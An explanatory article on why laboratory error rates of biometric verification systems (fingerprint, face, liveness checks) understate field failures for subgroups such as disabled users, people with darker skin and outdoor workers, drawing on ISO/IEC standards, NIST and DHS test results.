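# Why laboratory error rates understate field failures for some groups of users

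## What a biometric error rate measures

Biometric verification is the automated checking of a person's claim to an identity against a measurement of the body or of behaviour: a fingerprint, a face, a voice, a way of typing. People use it to unlock phones, pass border gates and clock in at work. The person claims to be somebody the system has on file, and the system compares a fresh measurement with the stored one. (Identification is a different task, in which a system searches a whole database for someone who has made no claim.)

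Before a company or government agency installs a biometric system, somebody usually tests it and reports an error rate. That rate depends on what the tester counted, and for some users it can differ from the error rate in the field by a factor of ten. Buyers still read it as a forecast. If 2% of tries went wrong in the test, they expect about 2% to go wrong in use.

Testers take most of their vocabulary from *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The standard gives the goal of such testing as "understanding and predicting the real-world error and throughput performance" of a system. The draft third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), has the same scope as the edition now in force.

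### From finger to decision

Before a new warehouse employee can use the fingerprint reader at the staff door, she has to enrol. She presses a finger on the sensor, which captures an image. Software finds the print in the image, cleans it up and extracts its features, which are measurements that distinguish this finger from others and stay much the same from one press to the next. If a quality check rejects the image, she presses again. The system then stores the features, or sometimes the image itself, as her reference. Many systems immediately run a trial comparison to confirm that the reference works.

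On later mornings she taps her staff card to claim that she is employee 417, then presses the same finger. The system repeats the capture and extracts a new set of features, called the probe. An algorithm compares the probe with reference 417 and returns a similarity score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the system declares a match. It then opens the door or keeps it shut according to rules the operator has chosen, including how many tries a person gets.

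Fingerprint systems need a threshold because two presses of one finger never produce identical images, so somebody has to decide how much difference to tolerate. The finger lands at a slightly different angle, or the skin is drier than it was on enrolment day, and the sensor adds noise. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for logging in to US government services, gives this variation as the reason for a threshold.

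### One threshold, two errors

Two things can go wrong in the comparison. The employee's finger may fail to match her own reference, or a colleague's finger may match it. The corresponding rates are:

- **False non-match rate (FNMR)**: of all completed comparisons of people with their own references, the share that the system declares non-matches.
- **False match rate (FMR)**: of all completed comparisons between two different people, the share that the system declares matches.

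Both rates count only completed comparisons, so they exclude people who could not enrol or whose finger gave no usable image. In the usual test for false matches, each person presents a finger in the ordinary way, and the tester compares it with a stranger's reference. The false match rate therefore does not measure how well a system resists forgery, and the ISO/IEC standard does not cover deliberate attacks.

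Both rates depend on the threshold, and a toy example shows how. Suppose a tester has ten scores from employees compared with their own references, and ten from employees compared with somebody else's. (The numbers are invented, and a real test needs far more.)

- Own reference: 42, 58, 66, 71, 75, 80, 84, 88, 91, 95
- Somebody else's: 5, 9, 14, 18, 22, 27, 33, 40, 51, 62

| Threshold | Owners turned away | FNMR | Strangers matched | FMR |
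|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | none | 0% | 40, 51, 62 | 30% |
| 50 | 42 | 10% | 51, 62 | 20% |
| 60 | 42, 58 | 20% | 62 | 10% |
| 70 | 42, 58, 66 | 30% | none | 0% |

No threshold removes both errors, because the strangers' and owners' scores overlap. One stranger scored 62, and two owners scored lower. A better algorithm or sensor can reduce the overlap, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

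If the employee who scored 42 gets about that score every morning, perhaps because years of manual work have worn down her fingertips, then raising the threshold from 35 to 50 shuts her out and doesn't affect her nine colleagues, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

NIST explains that operators usually set strict thresholds to keep the false match rate low, because a rejected user can often try again or log in another way. This is sensible if each person is rejected only occasionally, but less so for someone the biometric reader rejects every few days.

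A single figure such as "99% accurate" therefore means very little. Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administered its tests of face recognition algorithms, made this point in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), and said that a fair account needs both the false match rate and the false non-match rate. ISO/IEC require testers to report the two rates together, at the same threshold. They also advise against popular one-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is measured at the threshold where the two rates are equal, a setting few operators would choose for a door.

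*Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a March 2026 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, gives an example of a properly quoted result. An algorithm from the company Iris ID had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001 on photographs from border crossings. This means that at a threshold strict enough that only one in a million pairs of strangers would match, the algorithm failed to match about 1.1% of pairs that showed the same person.

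### Three kinds of test

Where do the scores come from? ISO/IEC distinguish three types of evaluation.

A *technology evaluation* runs one or more algorithms on stored samples, which the developers must not have had beforehand. For the warehouse reader, the tester would run the comparison software on a set of fingerprint images, without anyone using the door. A *scenario evaluation* measures a complete system in a simulated application. The tester would set up a mock door and recruit volunteers to enrol and come back later. An *operational evaluation* measures the system in its actual setting with its actual users. The tester would study what happens at the warehouse door when employees come to work.

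ISO/IEC compare the three types point by point in an annex. These are the differences that matter most for prediction:

| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | An algorithm that extracts or compares features | The whole system | The whole system |
| Who controls the users' behaviour | Nobody during the test, since the samples already exist | The test staff | Nobody |
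| Whether the tester knows who each person really was | Yes, apart from errors in collecting and merging the data | Yes, apart from such errors and any behaviour the staff failed to notice | Only as far as the site's own controls and instruments allow |
| Whether users see the result of each try | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a second run gives the same result | Yes, because the samples are fixed | Nearly, if the staff control the setting and the volunteers | No |

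In the table, the technology evaluation has the most control and repeatability but is the least like a working door. The operational evaluation is realistic, but the tester may not know whether a decision was correct. For example, if the warehouse log shows a rejection for employee 417's card, the reader may have wrongly rejected her because her finger was dry, or correctly rejected her husband, who works the same shift and picked up her card by mistake. Live systems also tend to provide only decisions and no scores, so a tester cannot easily work out what would have happened at a different threshold.

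In a live system, the quality check can prompt the user to press again, which is impossible with stored images. For this reason, ISO/IEC warn that tests on a common collection may not reflect the performance of the total system and may favour some products over others. They also note that users adapt to the reader, learning to place the finger carefully if it is strict and becoming careless if it is lenient. The images in a collection therefore partly reflect the settings of the reader that captured them. The toy table above does not account for this, because it assumes that the twenty scores stay the same when the threshold changes.

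A laboratory error rate is one that testers measure before deployment, using stored samples or a controlled trial. A field failure is any case in which a legitimate user of a deployed system does not get the correct outcome. Field failure is the broader concept because it includes cases in which no biometric comparison takes place. For example, an employee whose fingerprint the reader could never enrol has to call a guard every morning, and each of those mornings counts as a field failure.

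### What a rate belongs to

A biometric system's error rate varies with who uses it and under what conditions. ISO/IEC write that performance figures can be "highly application-, environment- and population-dependent", and they list many influences in a long annex. For example, children and older people tend to have more false non-matches than average, humidity changes how damp a fingertip is, and users place the finger better once they are familiar with the machine.

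The operator's rules also affect error rates. A stricter quality check can lower both the false match rate and the false non-match rate because it rejects poor images before they are compared. The algorithm then appears more accurate, even though more people press the reader without producing an image the system accepts.

Even the ranking of algorithms depends on the type of photograph. In the NIST results that Biometric Update reported, one algorithm from the company ROC had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on police mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs, but ranked fourteenth on faces turned 45 degrees or more. That is a small drop among more than 350 algorithms, but the last ranking is the most relevant one for a buyer whose cameras photograph people from the side.

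According to ISO/IEC, a test average is the best available forecast when the volunteers are representative of the people the system will serve, each volunteer has one reference, and all make the same number and pattern of tries. If these conditions aren't met, the tester may weight the results, for instance so that a few heavy users don't dominate the total. Test reports must also describe the volunteers' demographics, how the tester recruited them and how closely they mirrored the intended users. These rules help a great deal in making the average accurate, but even an accurate average can mislead.

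### What the average hides

Suppose the warehouse has 10,000 workers, and the test was flawless. For 95% of them the reader fails to match 1% of the time. The other 5% form a subgroup, meaning a set of users who share a trait that may affect performance, such as age, skin tone, disability, occupation or device. For them it fails 20% of the time. The reported rate is the weighted average:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

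If each of the 10,000 workers makes one comparison, the majority of 9,500 will have 95 failures and the minority of 500 will have 100, so 5% of the workers will have more than half of the failures. The overall rate of 1.95% is about twice the majority's rate of 1% and about a tenth of the minority's rate of 20%. With two entries a day, five days a week, a worker in the majority can expect one failure every ten weeks, and a worker in the minority can expect two a week.

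A buyer who knows only the overall rate of 1.95% cannot work out the subgroup's 20%. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of users and the overall rate is *r*, the subgroup's rate can be anything up to *r*/*w*, which it reaches when nobody else fails, or up to 100% if that is smaller. The overall rate is therefore less informative about smaller groups. With an overall rate of 1.95%, a subgroup that makes up 5% of users could have any failure rate from zero to 39%, and one that makes up 1% could fail every time.

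The mix of users can also differ between the laboratory and the field. With the same failure rates for each group as before, a test on office volunteers, none of whom belong to the minority, gives a laboratory rate of 1%. If the same reader is installed on a building site where the minority makes up 30% of the workforce, the rate rises to 6.7%, even though the reader performs no worse for either group.

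Reporting the two groups separately would avoid all of this, but the rules mostly leave that choice to testers. ISO/IEC require testers to record who took part, but say only that separate error rates for different classes of people "can be useful". The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, makes the evaluation of differences across demographic groups optional in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). NIST's *FRTE Demographics* does give summary figures for how both error rates of face recognition algorithms vary by age, sex and race.

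NIST's own login guidelines are stricter, but only about false matches. They require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, with sex and skin tone among the categories to consider where these affect performance. For false non-matches, they recommend a rate under 5% and name no groups. The warehouse reader, at 1.95%, would meet that recommendation. So would a reader that always rejected the same 4% of users and rejected everyone else 1% of the time, since its average is 4.96%. The guidelines also call for one fixed threshold, on the ground that changing it for each demographic group is not feasible, so a group whose match scores tend to be low must meet the same threshold as everyone else.

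Laboratory rates can still be useful. If the groups in the warehouse had similar failure rates, the average would describe everyone well, and for the 9,500 it overstated the failure rate. But a single rate does not show whether the groups differ. Anyone approving such a system needs to know when the laboratory figure is misleading for particular users, by how much, and how a tester can find out before those users try to get in.

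## Counting the people who never reach a comparison

Suppose a tester tries the warehouse reader on 1,000 volunteers and reports a false non-match rate of 1%. More than ten people may have had trouble, because the rate includes only volunteers who had a finger the sensor could read, a stored reference, and a second usable image from a later day. The tester leaves anyone who lacks one of these out of the total and doesn't count the failure as an error.

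### How people drop out

Some people are missing from the results because they never take the test. ISO/IEC warn that a group of volunteers may contain too few people with disabilities. Blanco-Gonzalo, Lunerti and colleagues (2018, *Biometrics*) tested face, voice and fingerprint recognition on a phone in Madrid with 41 participants, 21 of them from a rehabilitation centre for people with disabilities. Another 30 people had shown interest but then refused to take part because they didn't trust the technology.

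Enrolment also removes people from the later error counts. The **failure-to-enrol rate (FTER)** is the share of enrolment transactions that produce no stored reference, where a transaction includes all the tries the rules allow. Under the ISO/IEC definition, enrolment fails when someone lacks the body trait, when her samples stay below the quality limit, or when her new reference doesn't reliably match her in the trial comparison. Testers must then leave her attempts out of every later measurement except one kind of combined rate. This is reasonable because there is no stored reference to compare her finger with, but it means that people with very faint fingerprints may be excluded before testers start counting false non-matches.

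People who did enrol may not come back. *Biometric recognition of newborns and young children for vaccinations and health care* reports a trial of infant fingerprinting that enrolled 494 children, 241 of whom never returned to the hospital for their vaccinations. Nobody could check whether these children's fingerprints would have matched, though many might have.

People who do return can still fail to give a usable sample, for example because they have a plaster on their finger, the sensor doesn't respond, or the quality check rejects the image. The **failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR)** is the share of acquisition attempts that yield no sample fit for comparison.

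Finally, the tester may delete samples. ISO/IEC allow this only if the tester sets the criteria in advance and reports both the criteria and the number of samples removed. Their example is a fingerprint covering less than 0.25 square centimetres. They also warn that some vendor software records a transaction only if the person matched. Relying on such a log would badly underestimate false non-matches, so staff must record failures by hand.

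### Why stored images cannot show a capture failure

A collection of stored fingerprints contains only the images that the sensor managed to capture. If a man's finger was so dry that the sensor never responded, the collection has no file for him, and a tester who runs new software on it ten years later cannot know that he tried. If the staff collecting the prints asked people to press again until the print looked good, the earlier attempts may also be missing.

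Software can still fail on a stored image, for instance when the image is too poor to extract features from. ISO/IEC count these cases as failures to enrol or acquire, the same terms used in live tests, so the rates are easy to misread. A failure-to-enrol rate of 0.1% on stored images means that the software failed to process one image in a thousand. At a door, the rate would also have to include everyone who couldn't provide an image.

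### Putting the failures back together

For a system that allows a single try, ISO/IEC give a formula for the **false reject rate (FRR)**, the share of transactions by legitimate users that end in rejection:

FRR = FTAR + FNMR × (1 − FTAR)

The first term covers the tries that gave no usable sample. The second takes the remaining tries and counts those that the system failed to match. People who never enrolled are still missing, and the **generalized false reject rate (GFRR)** adds them:

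GFRR = FTER + (1 − FTER) × FTAR + (1 − FTER) × (1 − FTAR) × FNMR

Take two invented groups. Group A has a failure-to-enrol rate of 0.5%, a failure-to-acquire rate of 1% and a false non-match rate of 1%. For group B the rates are 5%, 8% and 1.5%. If 100,000 people from each group try to enrol, and then try once to get in, this is what happens:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Could not enrol | 500 | 5,000 |
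| Enrolled, but gave no usable sample | 995 | 7,600 |
| Gave a usable sample, but did not match | 985 | 1,311 |
| Total failures | 2,480 | 13,911 |
| GFRR | 2.5% | 13.9% |

The false non-match rates are 1% and 1.5%, a 1.5-fold gap, but overall failure rates differ 5.6-fold. In group B, more than nine in ten failures happen before any comparison, so the false non-match rate doesn't include them.

By convention, the generalized rate treats a person who could not enrol as rejected on every later visit. ISO/IEC call this typical, but they allow other methods and require testers to say which one they used. If the warehouse gives such people a working PIN, 13.9% overstates how many cannot get in, but it still correctly measures how often the fingerprint reader fails.

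Reporting the generalized rate is optional, although ISO/IEC recommend it for comparing systems whose enrolment or acquisition failures differ. The failure-to-enrol rate (FTER) and failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) are nominally mandatory, but a tester who reports how well the comparison software performs can state that they are unknown. Such a report could therefore comply by giving error rates of 1% and 1.5% for the two groups and listing both FTER and FTAR as unknown.

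### Who sets the quality limit

A setting determines which images count as too poor. ISO/IEC advise testers to use the setting the vendor recommends, and the vendor has an interest in a good headline figure.

Suppose enrolled workers press the reader 1,000 times. Under a lenient limit, the quality check rejects 20 images, and 39 of the other 980 fail to match. Under a strict limit, it rejects 60 images, and 9 of the other 940 fail to match.

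| | Lenient limit | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| FTAR | 2% | 6% |
| FNMR | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| FRR | 5.9% | 6.9% |

The strict limit cuts the false non-match rate to a quarter, but more presses end in rejection. Of the 40 extra images it excludes, 30 would have failed to match anyway and 10 would have matched. A brochure that quotes only the false non-match rate would make this look like a large improvement.

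ISO/IEC requires testers to calculate all these rates at the same quality setting. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the 2% from the lenient column and the 1% from the strict one, which together suggest a false reject rate of about 3% that neither setting produces.

A strict limit at enrolment makes sense because a poor reference can cause trouble every morning for years. *Feasibility Study on the Use of Biometrics in an Entitlement Scheme* (Mansfield and Rejman-Greene, 2003), a report for the British government on a proposed identity card, adds a reason to count unusable samples separately from non-matches. The system would search for people applying twice. An applicant who deliberately gave a smudged print would match nobody, and would get a second card if the system treated that as an ordinary non-match.

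A single quality limit can affect groups of people differently. *A large-scale operational study* (2024) examines age, gender and type of finger, and reports differences in fingerprint quality between segments of the population. Where one group's prints are poorer, raising the limit removes more of that group's samples, which may lower its false non-match rate.

### How many people are missing

Mansfield and Rejman-Greene did not estimate how many of the roughly 50 million people to be covered by the British scheme would be unable to enrol. They wrote that the exact sizes of the exception groups were "unknown" and would depend considerably on how much help staff gave. They did have figures for a few causes. Perhaps one person in 10,000 has no usable iris, which would be 5,000 people in the scheme. More than one finger in 1,000 is missing or has only scar tissue.

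Those numbers are minimums, because they omit people who have the trait but give poor images of it. Mansfield and Rejman-Greene noted that women, children, older people and manual workers tend to have worse fingerprints, but gave no rate for any of these groups. They asked for a pilot with more than 10,000 people to measure the rates. Even a pilot of that size would include only about one person without a usable iris, which is presumably why they also suggested selecting some participants from groups already known to have problems.

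A British trial two years later did include a separate group of about 750 disabled participants. According to Finextra's *ID card trial exposes biometric failings*, 39% of them had problems enrolling an iris, and 0.62% could not enrol in any of the three biometrics on offer. Everyone in the general sample of about 2,000 could enrol in at least one. Privacy International's *UK Identity Cards* (2018) extrapolated from the trial to more than 60,000 disabled people who could not register at all. That fits 0.62% of roughly ten million people, but the percentage is based on only about five participants, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.5%, or 20,000 to 150,000 people.

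In the Home Office's *Biometric self-enrolment feasibility trials* (2022), 545 people captured their own faces and fingerprints at kiosks and on phones. Success in capturing fingerprints fell with age on both, though the size of the effect is less clear. The best kiosk had a completion rate of 97%. In a separate measure, the best kiosk result for matching people to their passport photographs in a large database left 1% unmatched. These may be different kiosks, but the comparison suggests that completing the capture process can be at least as big an obstacle as matching.

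The Madrid trial shows how excluding low-quality samples can hide a difference between groups. Participants had to hold down a button on the phone while speaking. On the first visit, 40% of the voice samples from people with hand or arm disabilities were of low quality, compared with none from participants without disabilities. Blanco-Gonzalo and colleagues excluded low-quality samples when calculating verification errors, so both groups have an error rate of 0%.

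For face recognition, counting the people and images that never reach a comparison reverses which group does better. On the first visit, people with hand or arm disabilities had a verification error rate of 11.7%, about half the 24% for participants without disabilities. But two of the five people in the disabled group could not use face recognition at all, and software found no face in a sixth of the group's images. With these failures included, the generalized formula gives error rates of roughly 56% for the disabled group and 26% for the others. Because one person more or less would change the result greatly in a group of five, the 56% is not an estimate for disabled users in general. It does show that the published error rate was not enough to tell which group was better served.

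Some of the people who never reach a comparison have ordinary fingers and faces. Simms, Bandason and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness and acceptability of biometrics to evaluate intervention coverage and contamination*, used fingerprints in Zimbabwe to link clients of a youth health service with participants in a later household survey. They scanned 300 clients twice and found a false reject rate of 0.94%. The service ran in community halls, where 36,957 of 36,991 clients registered their prints.

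In the survey, only 13,675 of 17,682 participants registered. Staff skipped the step for 1,235 people and 1,182 refused, which leaves 1,590 who could not register, or 10.4% of those who neither refused nor were skipped. Only 53 of them failed because of something about the person, such as grease on the hands. In 1,255 cases the scanner didn't work, wouldn't connect or had a low battery, and most of the rest came from mismatched software versions. The test on 300 clients was not wrong about matching, but it could not have revealed any of these failures because it used only people with two successful scans.

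The most useful recent figures include every rejection of a genuine person, whichever part of the product caused it. They come from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), in which 3,991 people in the United States used their own phones to photograph an identity document and their face. The best of five commercial products rejected 10.5%, three rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. Three of the five used face recognition algorithms that NIST had tested, and leading algorithms in those tests fail on around 1% of pairs.

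The difference can't all be attributed to capture, because an expired driving licence also counted as a rejection and the products also check that the face belongs to a live person. The General Services Administration, the US agency that ran the study, planned to work out later which step caused the most false rejections (GSA). The rates also cover only the 3,991 people who finished the tests of all five products. Fatima and colleagues suspect that people who gave up were less comfortable with the technology, so the true rates may be higher.

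### Signs that people are missing from a published rate

The quickest check is to track the number of people from recruitment to the final denominator. *Implementation of Fingerprint Technology for Unique Patient Matching and Identification*, a study at an HIV clinic in Kenya, reports a false reject rate of 10.7%, or 32 of 300 patients. But 307 patients had tried to enrol. Including the seven who failed to enrol raises the rate to 39 of 307, or 12.7%. Readers can make this correction only because the study reports both totals.

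The name of a rate is a poor guide to what is in it. The Zimbabwean "false reject rate" came from pairs of successful scans, which makes it a false non-match rate in ISO/IEC's terms, while the Kenyan one included some cases where the scanner had not responded. Other warning signs are:

- a false non-match rate with no failure-to-enrol or failure-to-acquire rate beside it, or with "unknown" in their place
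- a quality limit that the report doesn't state, or that differs from the one the site will use
- a test on stored images presented as a forecast for a whole system
- deleted samples without a count and a rule fixed in advance
- a group with a low error rate but far fewer comparisons per recruit than other groups

When the head count is available but the reasons for the losses are not, a buyer can still work out the range of possible failure rates. If 90% of recruits reached a comparison and 1% of those failed to match, then 0.9% of all recruits certainly failed. If the other 10% would also have failed, the figure is 10.9%. Without the head count, the buyer can't calculate the upper end.

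## Reproducing the conditions in which people are captured

A tester who keeps track of every volunteer can still report the wrong error rate for the warehouse door, because the same finger gives different samples in different conditions. The volunteers press the reader in a heated room, minutes after staff have shown them how. The employees will press it alone at six on a January morning, and the system will compare their prints with references they gave the previous spring.

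The ISO/IEC annex lists some obvious conditions, such as lighting and dirt on the sensor, and others that are easy to overlook, such as heel height, false fingernails, being out of breath, a change of supervisor, and whether users can see their own fingerprint on a screen as they press. Bad conditions usually lower sample quality, so more people fail to enrol, to give a usable sample or to match. Occasionally a noisy image produces a false match instead.

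### Why one change harms some people more

Some people normally score only just above the threshold, so a small drop in score is enough to make them fail. The ten employees scored from 42 to 95 against their own references, with the threshold at 50. If a cold morning takes ten points off every score, the employee who scored 58 drops to 48 and fails. The employee who scored 42 was already failing, and the other eight still get in.

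A condition can also cost some people more points than others, and light is the clearest case. A camera records the light that comes off the skin, which depends on how much light reaches the face and what share of it the skin reflects. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured their volunteers' skin on a standard lightness scale called L\*, where 0 is black and 100 is white. The readings ran from 21.1 to 64.0. The usual conversion is

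share of light reflected = ((L\* + 16) / 116)³

which gives about 3% for the darkest reading and 33% for the lightest. In the same room, then, the camera receives about ten times as much light from one face as from the other. Dimming the lamps reduces both signals in proportion, but the darker face is the first to sink into the sensor's own noise. Automatic exposure can correct for this. It can also make things worse, for example when a bright wall behind the person leads the camera to darken the whole picture.

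A person's height affects the angle at which a fixed camera photographs their face. A camera mounted at 1.5 metres photographs a tall man from below and a wheelchair user from above, and may cut off part of the face. Distance also matters, because a face too close to the lens looks distorted and one too far away covers few pixels.

Instructions, supervision and practice affect how well people cope with these conditions. A traveller who uses the gate once a year gets little practice, and a blind traveller may need someone to line her up with the camera.

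### Four ways to handle a condition

ISO/IEC require testers to decide, before collecting data, how to treat each factor that might affect the results. They can vary it and measure the effect, fix it for the whole test, randomize it, or judge its effect negligible and ignore it.

Suppose that freezing weather dries out fingertips, and that 10% of the warehouse staff work outside in the yard. These invented rates are the share of presses that fail:

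| | Mild day | Freezing day |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor staff (90%) | 1% | 2% |
| Yard crew (10%) | 3% | 20% |
| Everyone | 1.2% | 3.8% |

A tester who fixes the weather by running the whole test on mild days reports an error rate of 1.2%. That is fine for comparing two readers, but it doesn't show the effect of frost. A tester who randomizes, spreading the visits over a year in which a quarter of the days are freezing, reports 1.85%. This is the correct average for the site, but it is less than a tenth of the yard crew's 20% error rate in frost. Varying the weather on purpose produces separate rates of 1.2% for mild days and 3.8% for freezing days, so the buyer learns that frost matters. To find the yard crew's rate in frost, the tester must also separate the crew from everyone else.

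If a tester ignores the weather, the results depend on whatever the weather was that week. ISO/IEC defend ignoring some factors, because controlling all of them would make an experiment needlessly complex, and they suggest preliminary tests to find out which ones can safely be ignored. These tests can mislead if they leave out the users whom a factor affects most. A pilot with indoor staff would show frost adding one percentage point, and the tester might reasonably call that negligible.

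The annex has worked examples of such decisions, and they differ in how much a reader can later learn about the test conditions and their effects. When daylight caused trouble, the suggested control was a room with constant lamps and no daylight, with nothing further to record. A buyer with a glass-fronted lobby can't learn much from that test. When a face system could hardly enrol anyone wearing glasses, the suggestion was to ask people to take them off, but also to count the wearers so that the failure-to-enrol rate could include them. In the example of sweaty fingers, testers don't control the weather but record temperature and humidity, so a buyer can at least compare the trial's climate with the site's.

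### The Homeland Security rallies

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has probably done more than anyone else to measure how capture affects particular groups. In March 2018 it held the first of a series of "rallies" at its Maryland Test Facility. There, 364 volunteers walked through a mock security checkpoint under realistic time pressure while commercial systems tried to photograph and recognize them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*.

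Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, analysed 11 of the face systems, with 363 volunteers. They ran every system's images through a single matching algorithm, so differences between the systems had to come from how each one took the picture. They also used the enrolment photographs to estimate how much light each volunteer's facial skin reflected. Skin reflectance had the strongest effect of the traits they examined, which included gender, age, eyewear and height. People with darker skin took longer to get through and had lower similarity scores against their own references. Reflectance also predicted these outcomes better than self-reported race did.

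The effect on scores was smaller in the more accurate camera systems and almost negligible in the best one. The same people, compared by the same algorithm, could therefore be at a clear disadvantage or hardly any, depending on the camera system. A test that used a better camera than the site's would hide the problem.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) repeated the analysis on a larger scale, with 148 combinations of camera and algorithm from the 2019 and 2020 rallies, which had 422 and 560 volunteers. For each combination, they built a statistical model of people's match scores, keeping only the traits that improved the prediction. Skin lightness stayed in 61% of the models, while race stayed in 6%, always alongside skin lightness. In the models that kept height, taller people tended to score lower, which Sirotin and Vemury attributed to the position of the camera.

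A lower score does not always mean a failure, though. A person whose score falls from 95 to 85 still gets in, and a model can detect such a drop even when nobody is rejected. In actual identifications at the 2021 rally, the top systems identified more than 98% of people in every demographic group, and the worst had a 10% difference between groups (Sirotin, 2022). For volunteers with darker skin, the median system missed the rally's target, which Biometric Update (2022) gives as 95%. Good equipment had largely solved the problem by then, but a buyer who chose a middling system would still have had it.

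### A kiosk that worked on good photographs

A more recent scenario test at the same laboratory found the cause of one such failure. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), 624 volunteers used two face-capture kiosks that were in limited operation and awaiting a wider rollout. Kiosk A failed to acquire a usable image of 2 people (0.32%), and Kiosk B failed with 44 (7.05%).

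Among people of average age without glasses or a head covering, their model predicted that kiosk B would fail with 8.0% of those with the darkest skin and 0.45% of those with the lightest. Glasses multiplied the odds of failure by almost seven for everybody. (The odds are the number of failures per success.) The same multiplier has very different consequences for different people, as the model's coefficients show when combined:

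| Predicted failure on kiosk B | Without glasses | With glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Lightest skin in the sample | 0.45% | about 3% |
| Darkest skin in the sample | 8.0% | about 38% |

The right-hand column is less certain than the left because it depends on the model's assumption that glasses multiply the odds equally at every skin tone, and because few volunteers had very light or very dark skin.

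Before a face can be compared, software called a face detector has to find it in the picture. Kiosk B used an old detector from OpenCV, a free and very popular library. To test whether the detector caused kiosk B's failures, Cook and colleagues ran the standard OpenCV detector and two others on kiosk A's images. The OpenCV detector missed 8.4% of the faces, close to kiosk B's own failure rate, while a newer detector based on a neural network missed none. The third, from a library called Dlib, missed 4.0%, and height had the strongest influence on its failures. Its predicted failure rate rose from almost zero for the shortest people to 23% for the tallest, although with a standard error of 12 points.

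They then tried the same detectors on the same volunteers' enrolment photographs, taken from the front against a grey background, without glasses or hats. OpenCV's failure rate fell to 0.32%, and the other two had no failures. OpenCV's detector would have passed a technology evaluation on photographs like these, although it failed about 26 times as often on the kiosk's images.

In 2019, NIST found a similar contrast between two collections of stored photographs. According to the summary reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people, generally had more false non-matches on border-crossing photographs. Mugshots gave a different result, which NIST related to image quality, since police take mugshots with a setup designed to photograph people of all races well, and the border photographs fell short of the quality standards.

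A DHS report, covered by MeriTalk, gives some reason for optimism about finished products. The department's fully operational face systems worked more than 99% of the time on average. A prototype for airport security captured faces only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. DHS was adding a manual option. The 99% average can still hide a lower success rate for one group, but scenario tests catch faults while there is time to fix them.

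### The time between enrolment and use

The passing of time is the hardest condition for laboratories to reproduce. A volunteer who enrols in the morning and returns that afternoon has the same haircut and skin, and still remembers how to stand. *Template ageing* is the change in error rates as a person's body, and the way they present it, come to differ from the stored reference. ISO/IEC require the gap between enrolment and the test comparisons to suit the intended use, or to be as long as practicable if nobody knows how long references will stay in service.

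Children's bodies change quickly, and a medical condition can change someone faster than ordinary ageing does. In the rally data, a short gap between images may make results for women look better than they would over a longer gap. When Sirotin and Vemury used reference images from earlier days, gender remained in 46% of their models, and men had the higher scores. With reference images from the same day, that share fell by more than half. In its coverage of a later DHS analysis of 158 systems, Biometric Update reports a suggested explanation, that women change their styling more often than men.

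The same-day references were also high-quality images, so the elapsed time may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a tester who enrols and tests people in one visit could report that a system works equally well for men and women, and a gap in performance might appear only later.

### Phones, dim rooms and nobody to help

More people now prove their identity from home, where the operator can't control the lighting or the camera. DHS has therefore turned to remote identity checks. These usually compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, check that the document is genuine, and run *liveness detection*, which is meant to distinguish a live face from a printed picture, a screen or a mask.

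SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) summarizes the department's 2025 evaluation of 3,024 combinations of these three components. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC staffs the laboratory and offers testing as a service, so it benefits if buyers are wary of vendors' claims. Many of the combinations may also never be sold. For the five complete products in the GSA study, SAIC gives a median of 85%. But requiring users to pass three checks accounts for part of the low acceptance rate. If each check accepts 77% of genuine users, and failures are independent, only 46% pass all three.

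The study by Howard and colleagues shows how much capture conditions can contribute to failures. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three phone models. In the first condition, a staff member guided them in ordinary office light (600 to 650 lux), checked the picture and asked for another if necessary. In the second, staff gave the same help in almost no light (at most 20 lux). In the third, an app gave the instructions and took the picture automatically, with no help from staff. All the volunteers did the third, and about half did the other two.

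The researchers then gave the images to nine commercial liveness detectors, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users. The benchmark was a rate below 3% on every phone. The rows for individual systems show the rate on whichever phone was worst:

| Genuine users wrongly flagged as fakes | Office light, staff help | Low light, staff help | Office-level light, app only |
|---|---|---|---|
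| Systems that met the benchmark | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Typical system, as predicted by the model | 1.4% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| System B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| System C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| System D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| System G | 0% | 2% | 0% |

System C made no errors in office light, but in the dark it rejected two thirds of genuine users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Users of this product therefore fall into subgroups according to the phone they own. Across all the systems, Howard and colleagues estimate that error rates vary almost as much between phones as between vendors, and they tested only three of the thousands of phone models in use.

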